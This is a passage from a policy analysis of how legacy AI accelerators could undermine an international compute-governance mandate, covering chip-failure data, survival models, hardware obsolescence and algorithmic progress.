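According to Astral Codex Ten, much of the assurance comes from equipment and auditors at the data centre. In an open breakout, a new chip whose only safeguard was being in an audited building would count as a legacy accelerator, so continued scaling with such chips would add to the unprotected stock.

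Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A's verification is far from ready. He writes that the plan needs declarations and retrofits covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, but that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist and some of the core work has not started. If chip production keeps growing while engineers build those systems, most of the growth will happen before the new chips are protected.

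Some supporters of Plan A would prefer to limit the supply of chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a variant called "Plan A*", in which governments would heavily restrict compute to slow the development of better algorithms. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Under this variant, the old chips would also make up most of the world's capacity for much of that time, unless they wore out or inspectors dealt with them directly.

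MIRI's draft would control old chips directly, without relying on dilution, by requiring states to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into a declared facility within 120 days, whatever the age of its chips. Another clause could help a mandate that does rely on dilution. It would bar factories from making AI chips until inspectors can track the factories. Governments could likewise allow no new chips until governance features were ready. If they did this at the end of 2026 and the features took a year, the legacy stock would not grow in that time, and dilution could begin as soon as production resumed. The world would lose a year of chip output, about 75 million H100e, which the industry and its customers would resist.

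### New chips that escape the mandate

The formula assumes that every new chip is protected. If only a fraction c of new capacity is protected, the unprotected total after t years is the original stock L plus a fraction 1 − c of the added capacity, L × (gᵗ − 1). Dividing by total capacity, L × gᵗ, gives an unprotected share of (1 − c) + c/gᵗ, which approaches 1 − c over time.

The table shows what this means for a legacy stock of 50 million H100e and growth of 2.5 times a year.

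| Protected fraction of new capacity | Unprotected share after 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually | Unprotected capacity after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 6% | 0% | 50 million H100e |
| 99% | 41% | 7% | 1% | 57 million |
| 95% | 43% | 11% | 5% | 87 million |
| 85% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 160 million |

The rows differ little in the first year, because old chips still make up most of the unprotected capacity, but a gap in coverage matters more later. With 95 per cent coverage, the unprotected share falls from 100 to 11 per cent in three years, while the amount of unprotected capacity rises by about 70 per cent.

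A temporary gap in protection does less damage. *Compute Verification on Short Timelines* argues that new security hardware inside the chip may come too late for agreements before 2030, so manufacturers should change the circuit board or firmware. They might miss the earliest chips of a generation, but they could introduce the change partway through its years of production. The chips made before then would join the legacy stock, as if the mandate had begun later. With growth of 2.5 times a year, a six-month gap would enlarge the legacy stock by 58 per cent, but its share would still fall towards zero afterwards.

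A mandate written for data-centre accelerators would also miss gaming chips, which can do AI calculations. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains the concern behind Plan A's proposals for consumer hardware, which is that a boom in consumer electronics could let one actor collect a dangerous quantity unnoticed. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would cap it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. Unlike AI compute, consumer computing power is not growing exponentially. If its output stayed constant while AI chips multiplied, its share would shrink, so it would not put a permanent floor under the unprotected share, though the amount of unprotected hardware would keep rising.

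A country that makes its own chips and stays outside the mandate is a more serious problem, because its output can grow along with everyone else's. Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of world AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, so China's current share measured in H100e is less than half as large. Some of that share is foreign chips, which a mandate on American designs would cover in future. Huawei is also likely to fall further behind Nvidia, so 95 to 99 per cent coverage is a better guess for the next few years than 85 per cent, even if China refused to take part.

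The world average would still not show where the unprotected chips were. If 5 per cent of new capacity came from one country that put no governance features on its chips, the world's unprotected share would settle at about 5 per cent. In that country nearly all new capacity would be unprotected, and adding protected chips elsewhere would not change that.

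## How long the old chips keep working

Dilution reduces the old chips' share of the world's capacity, but the number of working old chips falls only when they break or someone destroys them. Published failure records suggest that 1 to 5 per cent of AI chips break permanently each year, so most of the old chips would still work after the five or six years over which their owners depreciate them.

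### Failure, replacement and resale

"Retirement" can mean three things. A chip may fail, its owner may replace it while it still works because a newer chip earns more from the same electricity and floor space, or its owner may sell it to someone who keeps running it in another data centre. These are much the same to an investor, since the chip stops earning money for its first owner, but only failure removes the chip from breakout capacity. A replaced chip sitting in a warehouse is still a legacy accelerator, and so is a resold one, though if the buyer is abroad, a different state can now seize it.

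An AI chip can lose most of its commercial value long before it stops working. Nvidia's V100 came out in 2018 at about $10,000. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster built from 128 second-hand V100s, bought in 2024 for about $200 each. By March 2026 the price had fallen to between $50 and $60. The whole cluster, including second-hand processors, circuit boards and network cards, cost $32,000, roughly the list price of one H100 at the time. It ran language models for a year.

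Data centres typically replace their GPUs (the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes) about three years after delivery, when the warranty ends, according to Cao and colleagues. They add that the second-hand market is spread over many countries and less subject to export controls than the market for new chips. Resale could move legacy accelerators to states that could not buy them new, and each sale makes a chip harder for inspectors to track.

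MIRI's draft treaty restricts sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips. In notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, the drafters explain that they did this because an AI chip's life cycle is "typically only a few years". That fairly describes commercial use, but a state that bought chips as a member and then left the treaty could keep using them for as long as they worked.

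### The dispute over useful life

Epoch AI says the typical lifespan of an AI chip is probably three to six years, though it calls the exact figure "a matter of controversy". It thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

Much of the controversy is about accounting. A company spreads the cost of a server over its expected useful life, so assuming a longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit. At the start of 2025, Amazon and Meta, two of the largest buyers, changed their estimates in opposite directions. Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate for servers to five and a half years. Alphabet and Microsoft were using six years.

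The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that these depreciation periods were too long for chips with a product cycle of two to three years, and that the companies were overstating their profits. The same month, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that all of the company's A100s, released in 2020, were booked. He also said that when a contract for some H100s ended, CoreWeave re-rented them at 95 per cent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in its chips being seen as long-lasting because it borrows against them, but its rentals are at least evidence that five-year-old chips were still working and in demand.

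Burry's argument could be right without making much difference to a breakout. H100s would still work even if newer chips made them unprofitable after three years.

### What the failure studies counted

Most published failure figures count interruptions to computing jobs, not dead chips. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in step, so a fault in one usually stops them all. Engineers record the stop, but the GPU often works again after a reset. Only permanent faults shrink the legacy stock. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) distinguishes these faults, where a vendor has to repair or replace the hardware, from transient ones, such as a network link that briefly drops out.

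The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. If each of those 220 interruptions had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost 1.4 per cent of the GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. Including the 48 interruptions from other GPU problems would raise the annual rate to 11 per cent.

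These figures are close to an upper limit for that cluster. The run needed all its GPUs at once, so nearly every dead GPU would have interrupted it. But many interruptions came from GPUs that recovered, and one unreliable GPU could cause several.

Meta has since reduced its interruption rate. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPU's processor or main memory caused 205 of the newer job's 678 interruptions, equivalent to faults in about 3 per cent of the GPUs a year. Another 122 came from devices on the servers' internal connections, some of which were GPUs. Including all 122 would raise the figure to about 5 per cent.

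Salpekar and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Removing a suspect chip from the job lowers the interruption rate but doesn't mean fewer chips go wrong. A chip that Meta considers too unreliable for a run on 32,000 GPUs may still be useful in a smaller one.

A few bad machines can also cause a large share of the errors. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers. Errors were even more concentrated on Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues recorded 63,253 errors there on 848 A40 and A100 GPUs over 855 days. About 39,000 of these were memory errors from four GPUs, and one of the four produced 99 per cent of those memory errors.

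A GPU can keep working after some memory faults. When an A100 detects a memory error that it cannot correct, it tries to replace the faulty row with a spare. If that fails, it can sometimes stop only the affected program and mark the bad memory address as unusable. On Delta, these mechanisms kept the GPU working after 71 per cent of uncorrectable memory errors.

Cui and colleagues found three kinds of serious memory fault, which affected six, four and four GPUs. Even if these were fourteen different GPUs and Delta's staff replaced them all, the loss would be 1.7 per cent over the period, or 0.7 per cent a year. On 31 other occasions a server lost contact with a GPU, often because of a loose connection. Counting each of these as a dead chip would raise the loss to 2.3 per cent a year.

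Cao and colleagues counted part replacements over a year in a cluster of 128 V100 GPUs. They resolved 50 of the 58 incidents by resetting something and the other eight by replacing a part: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They report an annual failure rate of 6.25 per cent, which is all eight failures divided by the number of GPUs. Only one GPU was replaced, or 0.8 per cent, though with a single failure in so small a cluster, the true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. They had also tested the chips beforehand and rejected weak ones.

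The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and covers nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting failures, analyses the first serious error of each of 19,319 GPUs. The error was a memory error in 3,093 cases and a lost connection to the server in 1,127, so 22 per cent of the GPUs had one or the other. That is about 3.5 per cent a year if every GPU was present throughout, and more if many arrived later. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says both errors can lead to replacement, so Titan probably lost fewer GPUs than had these errors.

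The table gives these results as events per 100 GPUs a year, again assuming eight GPUs per server where a study reports by server.

| Study | GPUs | Event counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, general cluster | 16,000 | Large job failed because of any infrastructure fault | 30 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, vision cluster | 8,000 | Same | 11 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,000 | Fault in GPU or its memory interrupted the run | 9 |
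| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 | Same | 3 |
| *SSH-Net* (Titan) | 19,319 | GPU had its first serious error | 3.5 or more |
| Cui and colleagues | 848 | GPU had serious memory faults | 0.7 |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 | Operators replaced the GPU | 0.8 |

The two studies that come closest to counting dead chips report the lowest rates, but neither cluster is a good model of a frontier training run. Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, and Cao and colleagues used theirs to run finished models, which is less demanding than training. Newer chips may also be more fragile. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that the H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the A100, and most of a legacy stock would be newer than both.

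*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If these are rates for servers with eight GPUs, and each failure involves one GPU, then 3 to 7.5 per cent of GPUs fail a year, in line with Meta's figure. If they are rates for individual GPUs, the annual rate is 24 to 60 per cent, far above anything in the table. Even then, chips that the vendor can repair are lost only if it refuses to repair them.

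### The survival model

The simplest way to forecast chip survival from a failure rate is to assume that a working chip has the same chance of failing every year. The fraction of the original stock still working after t years is then S(t) = e^(−ht), where h is the annual failure rate. The number of chips lost falls each year because fewer are left to fail.

| Annual failure rate h | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Average life |
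|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 78% | 61% | 20 years |
| 9% | 91% | 76% | 64% | 41% | 11 years |
| 20% | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% | 5 years |

The evidence supports 5 per cent a year as a cautious estimate of permanent losses among chips in heavy use, and 9 per cent as a pessimistic one. None of the GPU studies suggests a permanent loss of 20 per cent a year. That figure comes from mistaking a five-year depreciation period for the chip's average physical life, and anyone who uses it will predict that a legacy stock disappears several times faster than the failure records suggest.

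If China added no chips to the 2 million H100e it had in late 2025, that stock would take 46 years to fall to the 200,000 H100e in the 73-day example at a failure rate of 5 per cent a year. At 9 per cent it would take 26 years, and even at 20 per cent nearly 12.

Failures do little to reduce the old chips' share of world capacity while chip production is growing quickly. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold each year, the old chips would make up 6 per cent of it after three years if none failed and 5 per cent if 9 per cent failed each year. Failures would matter more under a production limit like the one in MIRI's draft. If total capacity grew only 10 per cent a year after replacing broken chips, the old chips' share after three years would be 75 per cent without failures and 57 per cent with them. If production stopped altogether, only failures would reduce the world's capacity.

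The model's main weakness is that it assumes a constant failure rate. Electronic equipment often fails more in its first months, when defective units give out, and again late in life, as parts wear out. Most of Delta's serious memory faults appeared while staff were still testing the system, which fits the early part of this pattern. A legacy stock already past its first months might therefore lose fewer chips in the following years than the model predicts.

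Wear could have the opposite effect later on. If the failure rate rises in proportion to a chip's age, and 64 per cent of chips still survive five years, as in the 9 per cent case, then the share surviving after t years is e^(−0.018t²). After one year 98 per cent of the chips would still work, compared with 91 per cent at a constant failure rate. After eight years 32 per cent would, compared with 49 per cent. The V100s and the Titan records show that many GPUs last about seven years, but they are weak evidence about year twelve, particularly for newer chips that run hotter. The 46-year and 26-year figures for China are therefore better read as evidence that failures alone would not solve the problem within the lifetime of an agreement than as forecasts for the 2060s.

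### How a state could preserve its chips

A cloud company runs its chips hard because idle chips earn nothing. A state that wanted to keep the option of breaking out would care more about how many chips still worked when it needed them, and could accept lower output until then.

Working chips less can make them last longer. Kokolis and colleagues found that Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often on its general cluster, which trained language models, as on a cluster used mainly for vision research, and suggest that heavier workloads may explain the difference. Running a chip more slowly might also help. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a paper on detecting faults early, suggests lowering the maximum clock speed of parts that keep failing so they can stay in use at reduced performance. It also proposes moving unreliable servers to short jobs that are easy to repeat.

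Cooling probably matters too. On Titan, GPUs in the top section of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, according to *SSH-Net*, and earlier research had linked failures to how well the machine removed heat. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) modelled the effect of a GPU's position on failures on Titan in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. Operators can therefore control part of the failure rate. For example, a state with spare chips could leave the hottest positions empty.

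A state could also take parts from broken machines. The V100 cluster had 16 servers with two CPUs each, and it lost five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. If these eight failures had each hit a different server and nobody had repaired anything, half the servers would have been out of full service, although only one GPU had failed. By pooling parts, the owners could have restored all but three. The five servers with a failed CPU would have had five good CPUs between them, enough to equip two servers, and the other three could have supplied the network cards and GPU. In practice the state could buy replacement CPUs, which are on general sale. The GPU is harder to repair because its high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as its processor.

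To have 200,000 chips still working after five years, a state would need to start with about 257,000 if 5 per cent failed each year, or 314,000 if 9 per cent did. It would need fewer if it kept some switched off as spares. If it ran 200,000 chips and stored another 100,000, the spares could replace failures at 9 per cent a year for more than five years, provided they did not deteriorate in storage.

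It is uncertain whether stored chips would deteriorate, because these studies cover only GPUs in use. Much of the wear on a chip comes from current, voltage and repeated heating and cooling, so a chip that is switched off should age much more slowly. Moisture can still corrode contacts, some capacitors deteriorate with age, and the flash memory holding the firmware can lose its contents after many years. A state could limit these problems by keeping the chips cool and dry and periodically testing a sample. Installing the chips would add weeks or months to a breakout unless their racks, power and cooling were ready.

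Unreliable chips would slow a training run even if few of them died. On a run with 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure about every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs have to stop for ten minutes each time, only 44 per cent of the time goes to useful training. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the GPUs into groups, so that a failure restarts only one group while the others keep training. A violator could copy their published method, but making it work at that scale takes considerable engineering skill.

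### Spare parts and software from the vendor

A state that broke an agreement would probably lose access to the chipmaker's repairs, parts and software updates. Cao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because vendors no longer support much of the hardware they used. They conclude that anyone running such a cluster must either learn to diagnose and repair it or accept that more devices will need replacing. They also wrote their own software for running models on the V100s. A government could afford to hire many more engineers than a university group.

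Losing updates would matter most when a fault came from software. Kokolis and colleagues traced one wave of GPU errors to a software change, and a new driver (the program through which a server controls its GPUs) fixed it. Salpekar and colleagues found that a firmware bug left some storage drives unable to save data. Without the vendor, a state would have to find such bugs itself or work around them, which is sometimes possible. Cui and colleagues found that a small helper processor was the least reliable part of the A100 GPU, and they mention that Amazon's cloud division recommends switching it off.

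A state could also keep using the last software version that worked. If it did not change the rest of the system, its old chips would need no further updates to do what they did on the day it left the agreement. Losing vendor support would probably matter most for the newest chips, because the manufacturer might still be fixing their early faults when the updates stopped.

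## Whether old chips stay useful for frontier AI

An old chip that still works may be too slow to be useful for frontier AI. Nvidia releases a faster generation every year or two, while chips made before the mandate get no faster. Better algorithms, however, increase what the old chips can do. How useful the chips remain depends on the balance between these two trends, and on whether a violator has to match the best AI systems or only reach a fixed level of capability.

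### What makes a chip obsolete

A chip's speed in operations per second determines how long a training run takes, and its operations per watt determine how much power the run needs. A chip with little memory can hold only a small part of a model. The processor has to keep fetching parts of the model from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting if memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) is low. Frontier models are too large for a single chip, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

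The table compares four generations of Nvidia accelerators. Most figures are Nvidia's own specifications. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) derives the B300's speed and power from those of a larger system that contains it. The power figure for Rubin comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
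|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second | 624 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 17,500 trillion |
| 16-bit operations a second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | about 2,250 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| H100e per chip | 0.32 | 1 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Power per chip | 400 W | 700 W | 1,100 W | about 1,800 W |
| 8-bit operations a second per watt | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 9.7 trillion |
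| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Speed of links to nearby chips | 0.6 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Chips in a fast-linked group | 8 | 8 | 8 or 72 | 72 |

Old chips have more memory relative to their speed than new ones, because speed has grown faster than memory. From the A100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed grew 28-fold while memory size grew less than fourfold. Across the 102 Nvidia data-centre chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, but memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A fleet of 200,000 H100s has 16 petabytes of memory, while Rubins of equal capacity have 6.5. The H100s also have about 50 per cent more total memory bandwidth.

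Yet in Epoch AI's model, one kind of Blackwell chip has eight times the capacity of an H200 to run AI agents (see the section on dilution). The size of the linked group probably explains much of this. Eight H100s in one server share 640 GB of memory over their fast links, while 72 Rubins in one rack share 20.7 TB. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. That is about 5% of the Rubin rack's memory, but the H100s have to spread the model over at least two servers, which exchange data over a slower network.

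The number format also affects the comparison. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the H100e measure counts 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations equally. The A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic only on integers, which works for running many finished models but not for ordinary training. It would have to train in 16-bit numbers, at half the speed its H100e value implies. Rubin's H100e value also overstates its speed for developers who need 16-bit precision, because the chip is 8.8 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but only 4 times as fast in 16-bit.

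### The same capacity from each generation

The table shows how many chips of each generation a state would need for 200,000 H100e, which could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in 73 days. Site power is the chips' own power multiplied by 1.4 to cover servers, networks and cooling. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each, which is about 1.4 times the power the chip itself draws. The same factor gives almost 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, which agrees with the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use.

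| Generation | Chips needed | Power for the chips | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 634,000 | 254 MW | 355 MW |
| H100 | 200,000 | 140 MW | 196 MW |
| B300 | 88,000 | 97 MW | 136 MW |
| Rubin | 22,600 | 41 MW | 57 MW |

The H100s need 25,000 servers and the Rubins 314 racks, but the extra cost of running old chips would hardly deter a state that already had them, along with the buildings and power they need. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, 73 days of electricity costs about $27 million for the H100 site and $8 million for the Rubin site. Even the A100s, which would take 146 days because they have to train in 16-bit numbers, would use about $100 million of electricity.

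More chips mean more failures and more network traffic, so an old fleet may sustain a lower fraction of its peak speed than the 40 per cent assumed in the 73-day example. A covert violator would also have to hide a site that draws more than three times as much power as one full of Rubins.

### Commercial and strategic obsolescence

A chip is commercially obsolete when its owner would make more money by replacing it. If a company has a 100-megawatt data centre and cannot get more power, it can run about 100,000 H100s, or 40,000 Rubins with the capacity of about 350,000 H100s. If it keeps the H100s, it gives up the capacity of 250,000 more H100s, which it could sell.

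Buyers have already shifted to newer chips. By January 2026 the B300 was bringing in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 per cent, according to The Decoder. Baseten, which runs models for customers, says in its guide *GPU Architecture Generations* that A100s now appear mostly in low-traffic or legacy systems.

Developers are still using the H100s they have already installed, even as they buy fewer new ones. Nvidia has replaced the H100's generation, Hopper, twice, but Hopper chips still power some of the largest American AI data centres, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A leading developer will also pay to rent these older chips when chips are scarce. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI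 opened in 2024 with H100s, and part of the newer Colossus 2.

Chips become strategically obsolete when a state can no longer use them to build the forbidden system in the time it has. This depends little on their resale price or electricity costs. A violator cut off from new chips cannot fill its data centres with Rubins, so it loses nothing by using the space for H100s.

A chip can also become strategically obsolete before it stops being profitable. A small cloud company with 20,000 H100s might profit for years from running modest models for customers. But its whole fleet would need two years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, so the chips would be of little use for a breakout if the forbidden system required that much computation. Strategic obsolescence depends on how many old chips a violator can bring together as well as on their age.

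Whether old chips stay useful also depends on which chips the violator could buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that US export controls left a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted chips and those anyone may buy, and that recently proposed changes could shrink it to 3.54-fold. Under the older rules, the legacy stock of a country under export controls would already be far behind on the mandate date, apart from any smuggled chips.

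### What frontier work old chips can do

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, takes a lot of arithmetic, and all the chips have to work in step. A state with older chips can still do it by using more of them. Nvidia, which sells both chips, projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month would take four times as many GPUs with the GB200, a version of Blackwell for racks of 72, as with the newer Rubin.

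Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, suits old chips better. The model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts. Separate groups of servers can do this independently, as long as each group is large enough to hold the model, and then send back their results, so the slow network between groups matters less.

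Old chips are weakest at running many copies of a finished model as agents. An agent works through a long series of steps and refers back to everything it has done, so the system stores its working history in memory. According to *AgentX InferenceXv3*, a benchmark report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, long histories strain the chips' high-bandwidth memory. The system then has to move data into slower memory and between machines. Nvidia says Rubin can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but it bases that claim on one model and quotes its cost comparison for highly interactive use. A violator with no customers waiting could process requests in large batches and accept slow replies, but old chips would be a much greater disadvantage if it wanted thousands of agents to do research quickly.

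This weakness applies mainly to Hopper and older chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, together about 40 per cent of the world's supply by operations per second. These chips come in racks of 72, which makes them suitable for running agents, so a mandate that began later would leave millions of them in the legacy stock.

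Experiments are the easiest work to give to old chips. Researchers test an idea by training many small models, each on a few servers, and the tests do not need to exchange data with one another. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for work other than running models for users or the training runs themselves.

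A frontier programme needs more computation than its final training run. If the final run accounts for a fifth of the total, a run of 10²⁷ operations requires a programme of 5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A violator with 200,000 H100e would have twice as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, but less than an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

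The violator might not need to match a company's whole programme, because it would have no products to serve and could read published research instead of repeating the experiments behind it. It could also start from an openly released or stolen model, which would save most of the pretraining. These savings would be smaller if the forbidden system were unlike any existing one, because the violator would have to do more of its own experiments.

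### How fast algorithms improve

The yearly algorithmic gain is the factor by which the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year. If the gain is 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations to reach this year will take 3 × 10²⁶ next year and 10²⁶ the year after.

The most cited estimates are that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. A 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues found roughly that rate for pretraining, using models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates: Epoch AI's, which implies that the computation needed halves every eight months; a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which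 implies six months; and a figure of around 3 from a study of prices, which implies seven and a half. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first estimate measures the computation that training takes, while the last is inferred from what developers charge for using their models.

Other methods give higher and much less certain figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from different tests on a common scale and estimates a yearly gain of a factor of about 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. As a check, it examines pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one's capability with less computation. These pairs gave yearly gains of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this check as quite unreliable because there are so few pairs.

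The highest estimate is for catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least training computation. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Unlike the estimate by Ho and colleagues, this one includes training after pretraining.

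This estimate may be too high. Developers may tune later models to do well on well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, so some of the apparent progress may not be real. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. A violator with old chips would have to do that computation when it ran the model.

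Catch-up estimates may still be the relevant ones for many breakouts. If an agreement forbids a system similar to one that already exists, the violator can learn from whoever built the first one. The lower estimates are a better guide when the forbidden system is more capable than any existing one, because the violator has nobody to copy.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and relaxing some assumptions behind the estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. A violator can read about a new algorithm in a published paper, but companies rarely publish their best data. The violator would have to steal that data or produce its own, perhaps with the help of an existing model.

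Small violators may also gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested past innovations on very small models and found that their benefits depend on scale. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. On a logarithmic scale, almost three quarters of the measured progress came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

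The experiments were tiny, though, so they are weak evidence about what a state could do with thousands of chips, where gains are probably closer to the larger figure. Even a cluster of 16 H100e running at 40 per cent of peak could do forty million times as much computation in a year as the smallest runs in this comparison. The concentration of gains in one change is more relevant. If progress comes mainly from rare breakthroughs, old chips might gain little for several years and then a great deal at once, which a smooth yearly rate would hide.

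### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the ageing of the hardware with the improvement of the algorithms. If L is the legacy stock on the mandate date, S(t) the fraction still working after t years, and a the yearly algorithmic gain, then

effective compute after t years = L × S(t) × aᵗ.

The result is in H100e at the efficiency of the mandate date. The table shows how effective compute changes relative to that date if 5 per cent of the chips fail each year, the cautious estimate from the failure records.

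| Yearly algorithmic gain | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 0.95 times | 0.86 times |
| 3 | 2.9 times | 23 times |
| 6 | 5.7 times | 186 times |
| 16 | 15 times | 3,500 times |
| 60 | 57 times | 186,000 times |

A stock of 50 million H100e would therefore have an effective compute of about 1.2 billion H100e after three years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and 9.3 billion if it grows sixfold each year. Chip failures make little difference, so the stock would lose effective compute only if algorithms almost stopped improving. If efficiency triples each year, seventeen days of algorithmic progress make up for a year of failures at 5 per cent, and about a month makes up for a year at the pessimistic rate of 9 per cent.

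The bottom two rows are probably unrealistic. They extend a rate measured over about two years, during which developers found many easy improvements to training after pretraining. The estimates also vary so widely that any forecast of effective compute three years ahead is uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more.

The formula also assumes that new algorithms help old chips as much as new chips, which may overstate how useful old chips remain. Developers design their methods for the hardware they have. A method that relies on 72 chips sharing a pool of memory, or on the 4-bit numbers that Blackwell and Rubin process quickly, will save less computation on an H100 and perhaps none on an A100. The value of a for old chips should therefore be somewhat lower than the published estimates, and the gap should widen as hardware changes.

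### A moving frontier or a fixed limit

The importance of effective compute depends on what an agreement has to govern. Aarne and Petrie think it is enough to govern the moving frontier, while Koopmanschap and Barten think the compute limit has to keep falling.

Suppose the frontier has F H100e at the mandate date and its compute grows by a factor f each year. The old chips' effective compute is L × S(t) × aᵗ, and the frontier's is F × fᵗ × aᵗ. The ratio of the two is L × S(t) / (F × fᵗ), because the algorithmic gain aᵗ cancels out. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The case for governing the frontier is that, if its compute grew at that rate for three years, the old chips' compute relative to it would fall to less than a hundredth of its starting value, however fast algorithms improved.

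If the danger instead begins at a fixed level of capability, which takes T operations to reach with the algorithms of the mandate date, the risk from old chips depends on how L × S(t) × aᵗ compares with T, not on how fast the frontier grows. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, L × S(t) × aᵗ grows 23-fold in three years, even while the old chips fall far behind the frontier.

The first calculation assumes that both sides gain equally from better algorithms. If followers gain more because they can copy, the old chips fall behind more slowly. For example, if the follower's algorithms improved 16-fold a year and the leader's 3-fold, the difference would offset the leader's fivefold growth in compute. These rates come from different methods and periods, so the example suggests only that compute shares can exaggerate how far behind a violator is.

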